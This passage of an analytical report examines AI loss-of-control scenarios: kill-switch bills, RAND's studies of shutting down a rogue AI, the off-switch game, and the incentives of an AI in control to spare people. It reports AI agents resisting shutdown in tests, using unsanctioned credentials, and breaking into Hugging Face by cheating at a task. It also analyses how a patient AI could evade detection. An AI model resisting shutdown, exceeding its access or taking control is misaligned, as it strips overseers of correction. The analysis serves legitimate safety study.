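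Most of these obstacles are legal and organisational, so legislators could remove many of them in advance. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Leading AI companies would have to build the kill switch (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues criticise the proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

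Officials also can't order the right shutdown unless they know what to shut down. In RAND's crisis exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack. Only after about a week of game time did they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. RAND wrote that delay into the scenario, so it is not an estimate of how long a real investigation would take. However, a week could be long enough for the AI to spread beyond its original data centre.

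Shutting down one country's whole AI industry would be simpler in one respect, because the government could order every large site to stop without identifying the system responsible. The harm to the country would be much greater, since every business that relied on AI would stop too and rival countries would gain on it. The order also would not reach copies of the system abroad. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, and quotes the objection that American systems would overtake Britain anyway. A switch would still be worth having for an emergency in a British data centre, but the objection is a good reason for countries to agree in advance on when they would all use theirs. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*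 (2025) similarly recommends closer coordination across countries and industries, and containment measures that developers prepare in advance.

Shutdown would be hardest in an economy where AI runs the farms, the power grid and the water supply. People might know where the machines were and have full authority to stop them, but switching them off would cut off their own food. The outcome would depend on whether people could take over essential services before stocks ran out. A country that needed six months to do this and had food for three would starve even if the shutdown worked perfectly. A year's supply of grain and enough people who could still run a power station might help it more than a better way to switch off the machines.

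Uncertainty about the danger makes the decision harder. Suppose officials expect a shutdown to kill 5 per cent of the population through hunger and cold, while leaving the AI running carries some chance of killing everyone. Counting only people alive today, shutdown saves more lives on average once that chance exceeds 5 per cent. But hardly any government would cause so many certain deaths to avoid a 6 per cent risk. Governments would want something much closer to proof, but most of their information about the AI's behaviour might come through systems the AI ran.

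A government might do better to stop the growth but keep existing farms and power stations running. Halting new mines and robot factories would reduce future wealth without reducing this winter's food supply. If the machines still obeyed orders, this could end a dangerous expansion with fairly little hardship. If they did not, crews could try to block the construction sites, but the AI might retaliate by cutting off their electricity.

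### RAND's study of the last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It assumes that the AI could survive without human maintainers. It considers three options: nuclear explosions high above the Earth to damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

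Using nuclear weapons to shut down the AI would probably harm people more reliably than it would harm the AI. As an extreme example, it would take about 150 detonations to strongly affect a tenth of the Earth's land with electromagnetic pulses. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy, because buildings weaken them and large computing sites may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable, and people would need it to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

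An internet shutdown would be less destructive, though it would still disrupt finance, public safety and much else. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private networks, so Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting all of it in time to help is impossible. A partial shutdown might slow the AI's spread and make its copies harder to coordinate, but it would not remove any of them, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet.

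Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work, but highly speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and the other would find and delete it. The second kind might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it as well. However, it would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

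Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, so countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and preventing one is all the more important. These conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks would probably be better whenever people could identify specific targets. The study therefore suggests that the fifth condition, reaching every copy, would be hard to meet, but it does not count against acting before the copies spread. An AI with its own robot factories would be even harder to defeat, because it could repair damage, and factories with private networks could keep working without the internet.

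### The off-switch game

Shutting the system down would be much easier if the AI did not resist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot would have reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, the robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

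Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is best because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

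The next table adds robots that are more confident and humans who make mistakes. For simplicity, each human is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one. In the published version of the game, humans make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Go ahead | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time | Wait for a judge who errs 50% of the time |
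|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 | −1 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The unsure robot in the top row is safe even when the human's judgement is very poor, because it switches itself off once the human errs more than about 43 per cent of the time. The robot that is 90 per cent confident stops deferring once the human errs more than about 18 per cent of the time, and acts without asking. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, and does worse by deferring to anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. An AI might come to regard a government minister as it would the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that an AI overseen by an imperfect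 human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

An AI running a country's industry would know much that its overseers did not. Suppose a reactor alarm sounds and the AI has good evidence that the alarm is false. Operators who can see only the alarm would reasonably shut the reactor down, but an AI with exactly the same goals might keep it running. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that such private information can lead an AI to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less to the human.

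In the original game, the robot can also learn what is best only from the human. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful. Companies competing for customers would therefore have some reason to build confident robots.

Most importantly, the result requires an AI that is trying to give people what they want. Bostrom's paperclip maker would know that people disapproved but would not care. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an AI that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference. Such an AI would learn nothing relevant to its goal from people's decision to switch it off. The game is useful for designing an AI that would accept correction, but it offers little reassurance if developers have already built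 an AI without that trait.

### Whether there would be a warning

A patient AI that wanted to avoid being shut down would behave well until people could no longer do it. Critics reply that AI systems come in many versions, and that weaker or more reckless ones would try to escape human control first and fail. Those failures would warn people in time to tighten control.

An early AI's situation supports the critics' view. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* notes that such an AI might have to solve the alignment problem secretly to make its successor share its goals. If that problem is as hard for the AI as it is for people, the AI might decide to escape early instead. The difficulty of alignment, which makes misaligned AI likely, could therefore also lead a misaligned AI to act sooner, when it is easier to catch.

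The warnings might stop while the danger remained, though. Suppose developers train 100 misaligned systems, of which 90 misbehave early and 10 wait. If the developers retrain or scrap the 90, only the patient ones remain, and the incident rate falls to zero. But 90 incidents would alarm almost anyone, so a surprise takeover is more plausible if nearly all the systems are patient from the start. A hundred million copies of one patient model are likely to behave the same way, so they provide far fewer chances of a warning than a hundred models trained separately.

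Some AI models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, though this does not establish how often they would do so in ordinary use. According to Colgan and colleagues, AI agents have acquired and used accounts and passwords that their operators did not know about, which would make it harder to stop them by cancelling their access.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and people have interpreted the incident differently. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Magazine*. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the agent had run amok. He said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it had done what it was asked to do by cheating. Both descriptions can be true, because an AI can still be dangerous when it is pursuing the task it was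 given.

Members of Congress introduced the kill switch bill within days of the news of the break-in. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic's chief executive was giving the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing AI development, the other being that AI had begun to help build better AI. He had earlier considered a 2023 call for a pause premature. This is good evidence that a visible failure can change influential people's minds, at least when the harm is easy to understand and no one's food supply yet depends on the systems involved.

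### Willingness to stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

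The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that under the group's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities would be two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The model's estimate is about a twentieth of the six weeks, largely because the company's other research continues while the training run waits.

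Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones. If this continued throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests making law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain. Waits cause more delay than a single late training run because they recur with each improved model.

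Giving up six weeks in a close race is a real sacrifice for safety, but postponing a model that has no customers yet is much easier than switching off one that runs customers' factories. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and its income depends on continuing. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block dangerous training runs.

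Half of American adults want a pause in AI development, according to a September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

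## Calculating when industrial growth would make the Earth uninhabitable

If nobody shut the machines down, industry could keep growing until it reached a physical limit. People would die as a side effect only if the Earth became deadly to them before then. One danger is heat, which every machine produces. A chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat at once, a motor does so through friction, and the light from a lamp warms whatever absorbs it. Products such as aluminium and plastic store only a little of the energy. Because space is a vacuum, the heat can leave the Earth only as infrared radiation.

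### The heat balance

Averaged over the whole surface, day and night, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates about as much back to space. If machines release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that as well. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, counted from absolute zero, so the new average temperature is roughly

*T* = 288 × (1 + *F*/240)^(1/4)

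where 288 kelvin (15 °C) is today's average surface temperature and *F* is the extra heat in watts per square metre. The formula assumes that the atmosphere goes on trapping the same proportion of outgoing heat.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Dividing that by the Earth's surface area gives 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, *Astrobiology*, 2024) compares this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Waste heat therefore hardly affects the planet as a whole today, although it does warm cities. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) quotes a warning from an early report on human effects on the climate that averaging such uneven heat over large areas gives "only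 very approximate results".

Eight doublings would multiply energy use by 256, to about 5,100 terawatts, or 10 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface, oceans included, would then give off on average about as much heat per square metre as London does now. The formula gives 3 °C of warming, but feedbacks would cause further warming. Warmer air would hold more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice would expose darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds just under 4 watts per square metre and, with these feedbacks, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At the same ratio, 10 watts per square metre would produce about 8 °C.

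The table shows what would happen if energy use were still 20 terawatts in 2035 and then doubled either every year or every thirty years. The last two rows show when machines would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and when the average surface temperature would reach 100 °C.

| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat added (watts per m²) | Eventual warming without feedbacks (°C) | Date if use doubles every year | Warming by that date (°C) | Date if use doubles every 30 years |
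|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2039 | 0.03 | 2155 |
| 8 | 5,100 | 10 | 3 | 2043 | 0.4 | 2275 |
| 10 | 20,500 | 40 | 11 | 2045 | 1.7 | 2335 |
| 12 | 82,000 | 160 | 39 | 2047 | 7 | 2395 |
| 12.6 | 122,000 | 240 | 54 | 2047 | 10 | 2412 |
| 13.4 | 222,000 | 435 | 85 | 2048 | 18 | 2438 |

The slow case is close to a well-known calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, published by Resilience, he calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in about 400 years. Murphy doesn't expect this to happen. According to UC San Diego Today, he made the calculation to show that past growth cannot continue indefinitely.

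In the fast case, warming lags well behind the release of heat because the oceans take time to warm. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates that it takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules to warm the climate system by 1 °C, and the sixth column uses this figure. If energy use doubled every year, the planet would have warmed by less than half a degree by 2043 and by about 7 °C four years later. Temperature measurements would therefore give very little warning, while electricity statistics would give much more if people still had access to figures that hadn't been falsified. Land warms faster than the sea, so people would feel the heat somewhat sooner than the averages suggest.

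The fast dates are also too early for an industry that starts small. If automated industry began with 1 per cent of today's energy use, it would need between six and seven doublings to use as much energy as everything else, which would delay the later dates by six or seven years.

MIRI claims that self-replicating machines could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. That would require much faster growth still, at least if heat were the cause. Warming the planet by 12 °C in one year would take about 180,000 terawatts, or 9,000 times present energy use. Causing that much warming in months would require industry that doubles in days or weeks and an energy source other than the sunlight falling on the Earth.

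### How much heat people could survive

Balbi and Lingam use thresholds of 6, 12 and 42 °C of warming. Without feedbacks, warming would reach these thresholds after energy use had doubled about nine, ten and twelve times.

Warming of 6 °C would ruin farming in much of the tropics and probably kill a great many people, but Canada and Siberia would still have farmland. With 12 °C of warming, many of the most crowded parts of the world would have spells of heat so humid that sweat could not cool the body, and even a healthy person could not survive outdoors. Survivors could live near the poles and on high plateaus. Warming of 42 °C would raise the average surface temperature to 57 °C, and hardly anyone could live for long without a cooled shelter. Heat could therefore go from killing many people to killing nearly everyone in about three doublings, which would take ninety years in the slow case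 and three years in the fast one, plus the lag while the oceans warm.

Feedbacks would lower the energy use needed to make the Earth uninhabitable. Calculations for very humid atmospheres suggest that a planet with oceans can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre until its surface becomes far too hot for life. The Earth already radiates 240, so about 60 watts of added heat per square metre might start a runaway process in which the oceans slowly evaporate. Energy use would reach that level in ten to eleven doublings.

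The phrase "boiling the oceans" is misleading, because people would die of heat or hunger long before the oceans boiled away. Even if machines gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and all of it went into the oceans, boiling them away would take nearly a thousand years.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when the surface would reach 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit. This would take about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, and 67 years if it grew by 15 per cent. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) rightly calls the 67 years an upper bound, since people could not survive anything close to 100 °C. But the estimate is much too short in another respect, because it applies the recent growth rate of data centres to all the world's energy use. Data centres used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Growing at 15 per cent a year from that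 base, data centres alone would take a little over a century to reach the limit.

### How far away today's data centres are

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. In April 2026 the agency expected annual use to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. By November its forecast for 2030 was roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

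Going from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours is one doubling. Data centres' electricity use would have to double between fifteen and sixteen more times before it added 10 watts per square metre. If each doubling took five years, as this one should, it would reach that level shortly after 2100. The IEA also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by between 1 and 4 per cent. Even 4 per cent is less than a tenth of a doubling. Present trends in electricity use are therefore not evidence that a heat limit is approaching. The danger depends on much faster growth, which has not started.

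Some warnings about AI and heat are really about greenhouse gases. Nolan (2025), in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*, describes a Meta data centre in Louisiana that will draw 2.3 gigawatts, for which the local utility is building three gas plants. Those plants are a climate problem because carbon dioxide traps heat for centuries after the gas is burned. The heat from the computers is trivial by comparison.

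Zhu and Zhu's "6.5-year countdown" is easy to misread in the same way. They take the heat needed to warm the planet by another 0.3 °C, bringing total warming to 1.5 °C, and divide it by the 2.19 × 10²² joules that the Earth now gains each year. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that greenhouse gases cause most of that gain. Data centres' electricity use in 2025 equalled less than a ten-thousandth of it. They also treat 1.5 °C as the point at which ecosystems collapse irreversibly, whereas most climate scientists describe risks that grow with each fraction of a degree.

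### What could supply the energy

An industry using 5,100 terawatts would need about 161,000 exajoules a year. Nachtrieb and Smith's table of resources lists about 640,000 exajoules of coal, oil, gas and uranium, enough for four years, including a great deal of coal that nobody would mine today. If half of the carbon dioxide from burning the fossil fuels stayed in the air, its concentration would rise about tenfold, enough for roughly 10 °C of eventual warming. Greenhouse gases from fossil fuels would do more harm than waste heat. Breeder reactors, which use nearly all of the uranium instead of a small fraction, could make the listed uranium alone last about five years, and the sea contains much more dissolved uranium.

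Fusion could last far longer. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in the oceans, could release 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough to supply 5,100 terawatts for about 100 million years. Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner (2019), in *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, had already noted that a carbon-free source such as fusion might let energy use keep growing exponentially, or even speed up that growth, and so warm the climate directly. If fusion powered the 100 trillion robots that Forethought thinks the Earth could support, their heat would warm the planet by about 6 °C before feedbacks. No fusion plant supplies a grid yet, and burning deuterium alone is harder than burning the deuterium-tritium mixture that most developers plan to use.

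All nuclear energy adds new heat to the planet, as does solar power beamed down from satellites. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Bright desert sand reflects about 35 per cent of sunlight and a panel about 10 per cent, so a panel there absorbs about 25 per cent more of the sunlight. This can add roughly as much heat as the panel supplies in electricity. A panel adds almost no heat over dark forest or open sea.

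Land limits how much power solar panels can supply. A panel that converts 20 per cent of sunlight yields about 40 watts per square metre on average, counting nights and cloud. Supplying 5,100 terawatts would take about 128 million square kilometres of panels, or 86 per cent of all land. Better panels and floating ones would raise this limit by a factor of two to four. Solar panels on Earth could therefore power industrial growth roughly to the point where heat becomes a serious problem, but not much beyond it. To reach deadly levels of heat, industry would need fusion, a vast number of breeder reactors, or power from space.

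Engineers can't avoid the limit by beaming the heat into space. As the physicist in Murphy's dialogue explains, a laser or radio transmitter needs high-grade energy. Waste heat is what remains after machines have used that energy. Sunshades, which Balbi and Lingam discuss, are more promising. Blocking about 4 per cent of sunlight would offset 10 watts per square metre. Offsetting 240 watts per square metre would require blocking all of it, which would leave the Earth warm but dark, with no crops.

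### Land, water, air and living things

Solar power, the most readily available energy source, needs so much land that hunger could come well before dangerous heat. Five doublings on solar power would take about 16 million square kilometres, the area of all the world's cropland. But industry could build on deserts first. The Sahara alone could supply more than twenty times the world's present energy use, enough for industry to double about four times without using farmland. For panels to replace farms within a few years, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, industry would therefore have to grow very fast, or its owners would have to prefer farmland because it is flat, near a grid and easy to build on.

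The loss of farmland could starve billions of people, but it would be much harder for it to kill everyone. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. At that rate, 10,000 people could live off 20 square kilometres, about a third of the area of Manhattan. For everyone to starve, industry would have to take nearly all the farmable land, and the survivors would have to be unable to fish, grow food under lamps or keep even one valley to farm. That is possible after eight doublings of ground-based solar power, when hardly any land would be left, but not after five.

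Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, thinks an AI's demand for materials and energy could push people to the margins, as people have done to other animals. Humans and their livestock now make up 95 per cent of the mass of all mammals. The comparison works well for mass death, because people cleared forests mostly to grow food, not to get rid of the animals. It works less well for extinction, because thousands of wild mammal species still make up the remaining 5 per cent. They survive partly because people left them some habitat and protected it in places.

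Water would run short in some regions early on. Cooling 5,100 terawatts of industry by evaporation alone would use about 66,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, more than the flow of all the world's rivers. Industry could use seawater or air instead, but river water might be cheaper for plants on rivers. Draining rivers could ruin farms and cities across a continent, but it could not kill everyone, because anyone with electricity and access to the sea could desalinate water. The last survivors would run out of water only if the oceans evaporated, and the heat would kill them before that happened.

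Suffocation is also unlikely. Burning all the fossil fuel in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would use only about 4 per cent of the oxygen in the air. Toxic gases and dust are a greater danger, because AIs running a factory without human workers or neighbours would have no reason of their own to filter its smoke. Local pollution could kill millions, but to kill everyone, pollution would have to reach poisonous levels over the whole planet and get through shelter filters. How much industry this would take depends on the chemicals, so there is no single threshold like the ones for heat.

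Machines might also consume plants and animals as fuel or raw material. All living matter contains very roughly 20,000 exajoules, which would run a 5,100-terawatt industry for about six weeks. Burning forests would therefore add little energy, but a fast-growing industry might still do it because forests are above ground and easy to reach. If industry destroyed all plant life, people would starve once their food stores ran out unless they could make food artificially, which no one can do at present.

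Dismantling the planet for its materials is the one side effect that would leave no survivors on Earth, but it is also the most remote. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules. That is about 40 million years of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about a week of the Sun's whole output. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output. By then, people would have faced every other danger in this list, and most of industry would already be in space.

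### Whether growth would get that far

Growth might stop before it makes the Earth uninhabitable. Nachtrieb and Smith list several brakes on AI, including rising electricity prices and more efficient computers. If efficiency improved enough that each doubling of industrial output needed only one and a half times as much energy, output would have to double almost fourteen times, rather than eight, for energy use to double eight times. Demand could also run out. At 5,100 terawatts, each person alive today would have a share of more than 600 kilowatts, and it is hard to see how ordinary customers would use that much.

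*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would prevent explosive growth, because the economy is still far from them. That is a good reply to the objection that physics would stop the growth before it began, but it doesn't show that anyone would want twelve doublings. The most likely reasons to keep going would be an arms race, unlimited demand for computing, or an AI with a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. Heat would do little to hinder the machines. A solar panel loses about 0.4 per cent of its output for each degree of warming, so 12 °C would reduce its output by only about 5 per cent.

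Industry might instead move into space, one of three outcomes Balbi and Lingam discuss, along with extinction and an end to growth. SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Nachtrieb and Smith call building solar collectors in space the obvious next step, though Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit.

Zhu and Zhu object that machines in a vacuum shed heat poorly and that launches use too much energy, but neither problem looks decisive. A flat radiator at 27 °C sheds about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, more than twice what a solar panel of the same area generates in orbit. A large methane rocket burns roughly 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it lifts, so equipment weighing ten kilograms per kilowatt generated would produce as much energy as its launch used in about two months.

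A better objection is that space industry would take time to grow. All the satellites now in orbit use perhaps 100 megawatts, and space industry would need about eighteen doublings to reach today's energy use on Earth. Factories on the ground could shorten this by doing most of the building, but they would have to expand first. Even a large industry in space would not make its owners stop building on Earth, though they would have less need to build here, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Whether people survive depends heavily on how much an AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone.

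Some people might shelter underground. Rock 100 metres down would stay cool for more than a century after the surface warmed, and a small nuclear reactor could power air conditioning and lamps for crops. Growing food under lamps takes perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts per person, or 50 to 100 megawatts for 10,000 people. No shelter like this exists, and its residents would have to make their own spare parts, filters and medicines for as long as the heat lasted. Heat could therefore kill nearly everyone within a few years, and the last survivors could die decades later, when their equipment failed. People who could repair everything they depended on might outlast the heat if the machines did not interfere with them.

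Finally, the owners of industry might choose to limit it. Energy use could grow 25-fold and add only 1 watt per square metre, which would warm the planet by about 0.3 °C before feedbacks and 0.8 °C after them. That much energy would be enough to make everyone on Earth rich by present standards, and further growth could go into space. Countries would need a treaty to keep to that limit, which they would pass in under five years if industry doubled every year. But every government would have an interest in a habitable planet, and measuring a rival's industrial energy use is easier than counting its warheads. If people were still in charge, they would have both the reason and the means to stop well short of disaster. An AI that had taken control could also limit growth, but it might have no reason to do so.

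## Whether an AI in control would let people live

Greenblatt disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely an AI in control is to have a reason to spare people, and how strong that reason would have to be. The strength needed depends largely on how much the AI would give up by sparing them. It would have to care about people a great deal to give up a tenth of everything it wanted, but very slight concern might be enough for it to give up a billionth.

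### What an indifferent AI would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers an AI that is truly indifferent to people and all other life. Such an AI could use almost everything that keeps people alive. Plants and animals contain energy, and Soares quotes Yudkowsky's phrase that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

Soares argues that an AI could use the resources of both the Earth and the rest of the solar system. This is his answer to the common objection that it could mine asteroids instead, since the solar system has far more energy and material than the Earth. In his view, it would burn the forests as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them, and use the Sun as well. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked anyone. He also thinks the AI would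 have a security motive for killing people, because those who had built one superhuman AI might build another, and killing them would be easier than guarding against that indefinitely.

In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares had not said how much the AI would gain. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. If industry had doubled eight times, for instance, burning all living matter would power it for only about six weeks. Another commenter pointed out that guarding each person with several superhuman AIs would not use much energy compared with what the person's own body needs.

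Christiano thought the main drawback of sparing people would be slower growth, since industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the places where people live. He guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Because so little would be lost, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that on wildlife, on strangers, and on showing respect to gods that most of the people involved don't believe in.

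Soares replied that he had been answering a narrower question, and he added a line to the post clarifying that it concerned only a truly indifferent AI. He is right that such an AI would have a reason to kill everyone if it gained a trillionth by doing so and lost nothing it valued. But he acknowledged that the argument for extinction also requires that AI won't care about people at all. He barely argues for this in the post. He states his view that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons.

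### Why a low price is not a reason

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that the size of the solar system would not keep the Earth safe. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compared this to the same fraction of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion, which is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to any stranger who asked, but he probably wouldn't. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare human survival to keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house, which almost nobody does even though it would be easy.

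Some readers correctly replied that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much as $77, but he gave it to causes he had chosen, not to an arbitrary stranger. An AI would likewise need some reason to choose people over the many other things that would take little of its resources. People do have a better claim to an AI's attention than a stranger has to Arnault's, because they built it and it learned from their writing. The comparison doesn't settle whether an AI that paid attention to people would also care about them.

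People might instead hope to support themselves through trade. The principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one would gain more from trading than from taking the weaker one's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed, and their numbers collapsed.

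People might do badly if they had to rely on trade with an AI to keep the land that feeds them. Feeding one person takes 0.2 hectares of cropland. Solar panels on that land would supply about 80 kilowatts, enough to run 800 robots as efficient as human bodies. Leaving aside the cost of the panels and robots, trade alone would give the AI a reason to leave the land as cropland only if the person's work were worth as much to it as the work of those 800 robots.

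### The cost of a delay

How much an AI would lose by sparing people depends mostly on how much it would lose by expanding more slowly. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies pass permanently out of reach every year, even for a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light. An AI that wants as many resources as possible therefore loses a little by setting out later. If the reachable resources shrink away over about ten billion years, a one-year delay loses roughly one part in ten billion of them.

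A more careful calculation gives a loss about twice as large. The region within reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) likewise puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. A one-month delay would therefore put about one part in 60 billion of the region out of reach.

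In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He concludes that it would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He suggests the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, slow down while it moved people in, and then carry on expanding.

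Less than a month looks optimistic if the AI intends to save everyone. Moving 8 billion people in that time would require moving about 3,000 every second, roughly twenty times the rate at which the world's airlines carry passengers. Supplying the shelters would be easier. Growing food under lamps for 8 billion people would take 40 to 80 terawatts, which is two to four times the world's present energy use but only about 1 per cent of what industry would use after eight doublings. Even if the work took ten years, the AI would lose only one part in 500 million from the delay.

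Keeping the Earth itself habitable would delay the AI's expansion more, because the AI would have to do more of its building in space. Greenblatt estimates this delay at under three years and probably under one. The length would depend on how fast industry was growing. Suppose an AI stopped at 25 times today's energy use, which would warm the planet by less than a degree, when it could have grown 256-fold before moving into space. It would start expanding into space between three and four doublings behind. That is more than three years if industry doubles every year, and about three months if it doubles every month.

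Greenblatt thinks digital copies of people might take far fewer resources than either. To make one, a machine would scan a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program, which nobody can do today. He suggests using around a trillionth of all resources for this, equivalent to a delay of about two days.

The table shows how much two kinds of AI would lose under each option. One values the distant future as much as the present, and the other values everything 1 per cent less for each month it has to wait.

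| What the AI preserves | Delay | Loss to a fully patient AI | Loss to an AI that discounts by 1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 11% |
| People in shelters | 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion | 1% |
| People as digital copies | 2 days | 1 part in 1 trillion | 0.07% |

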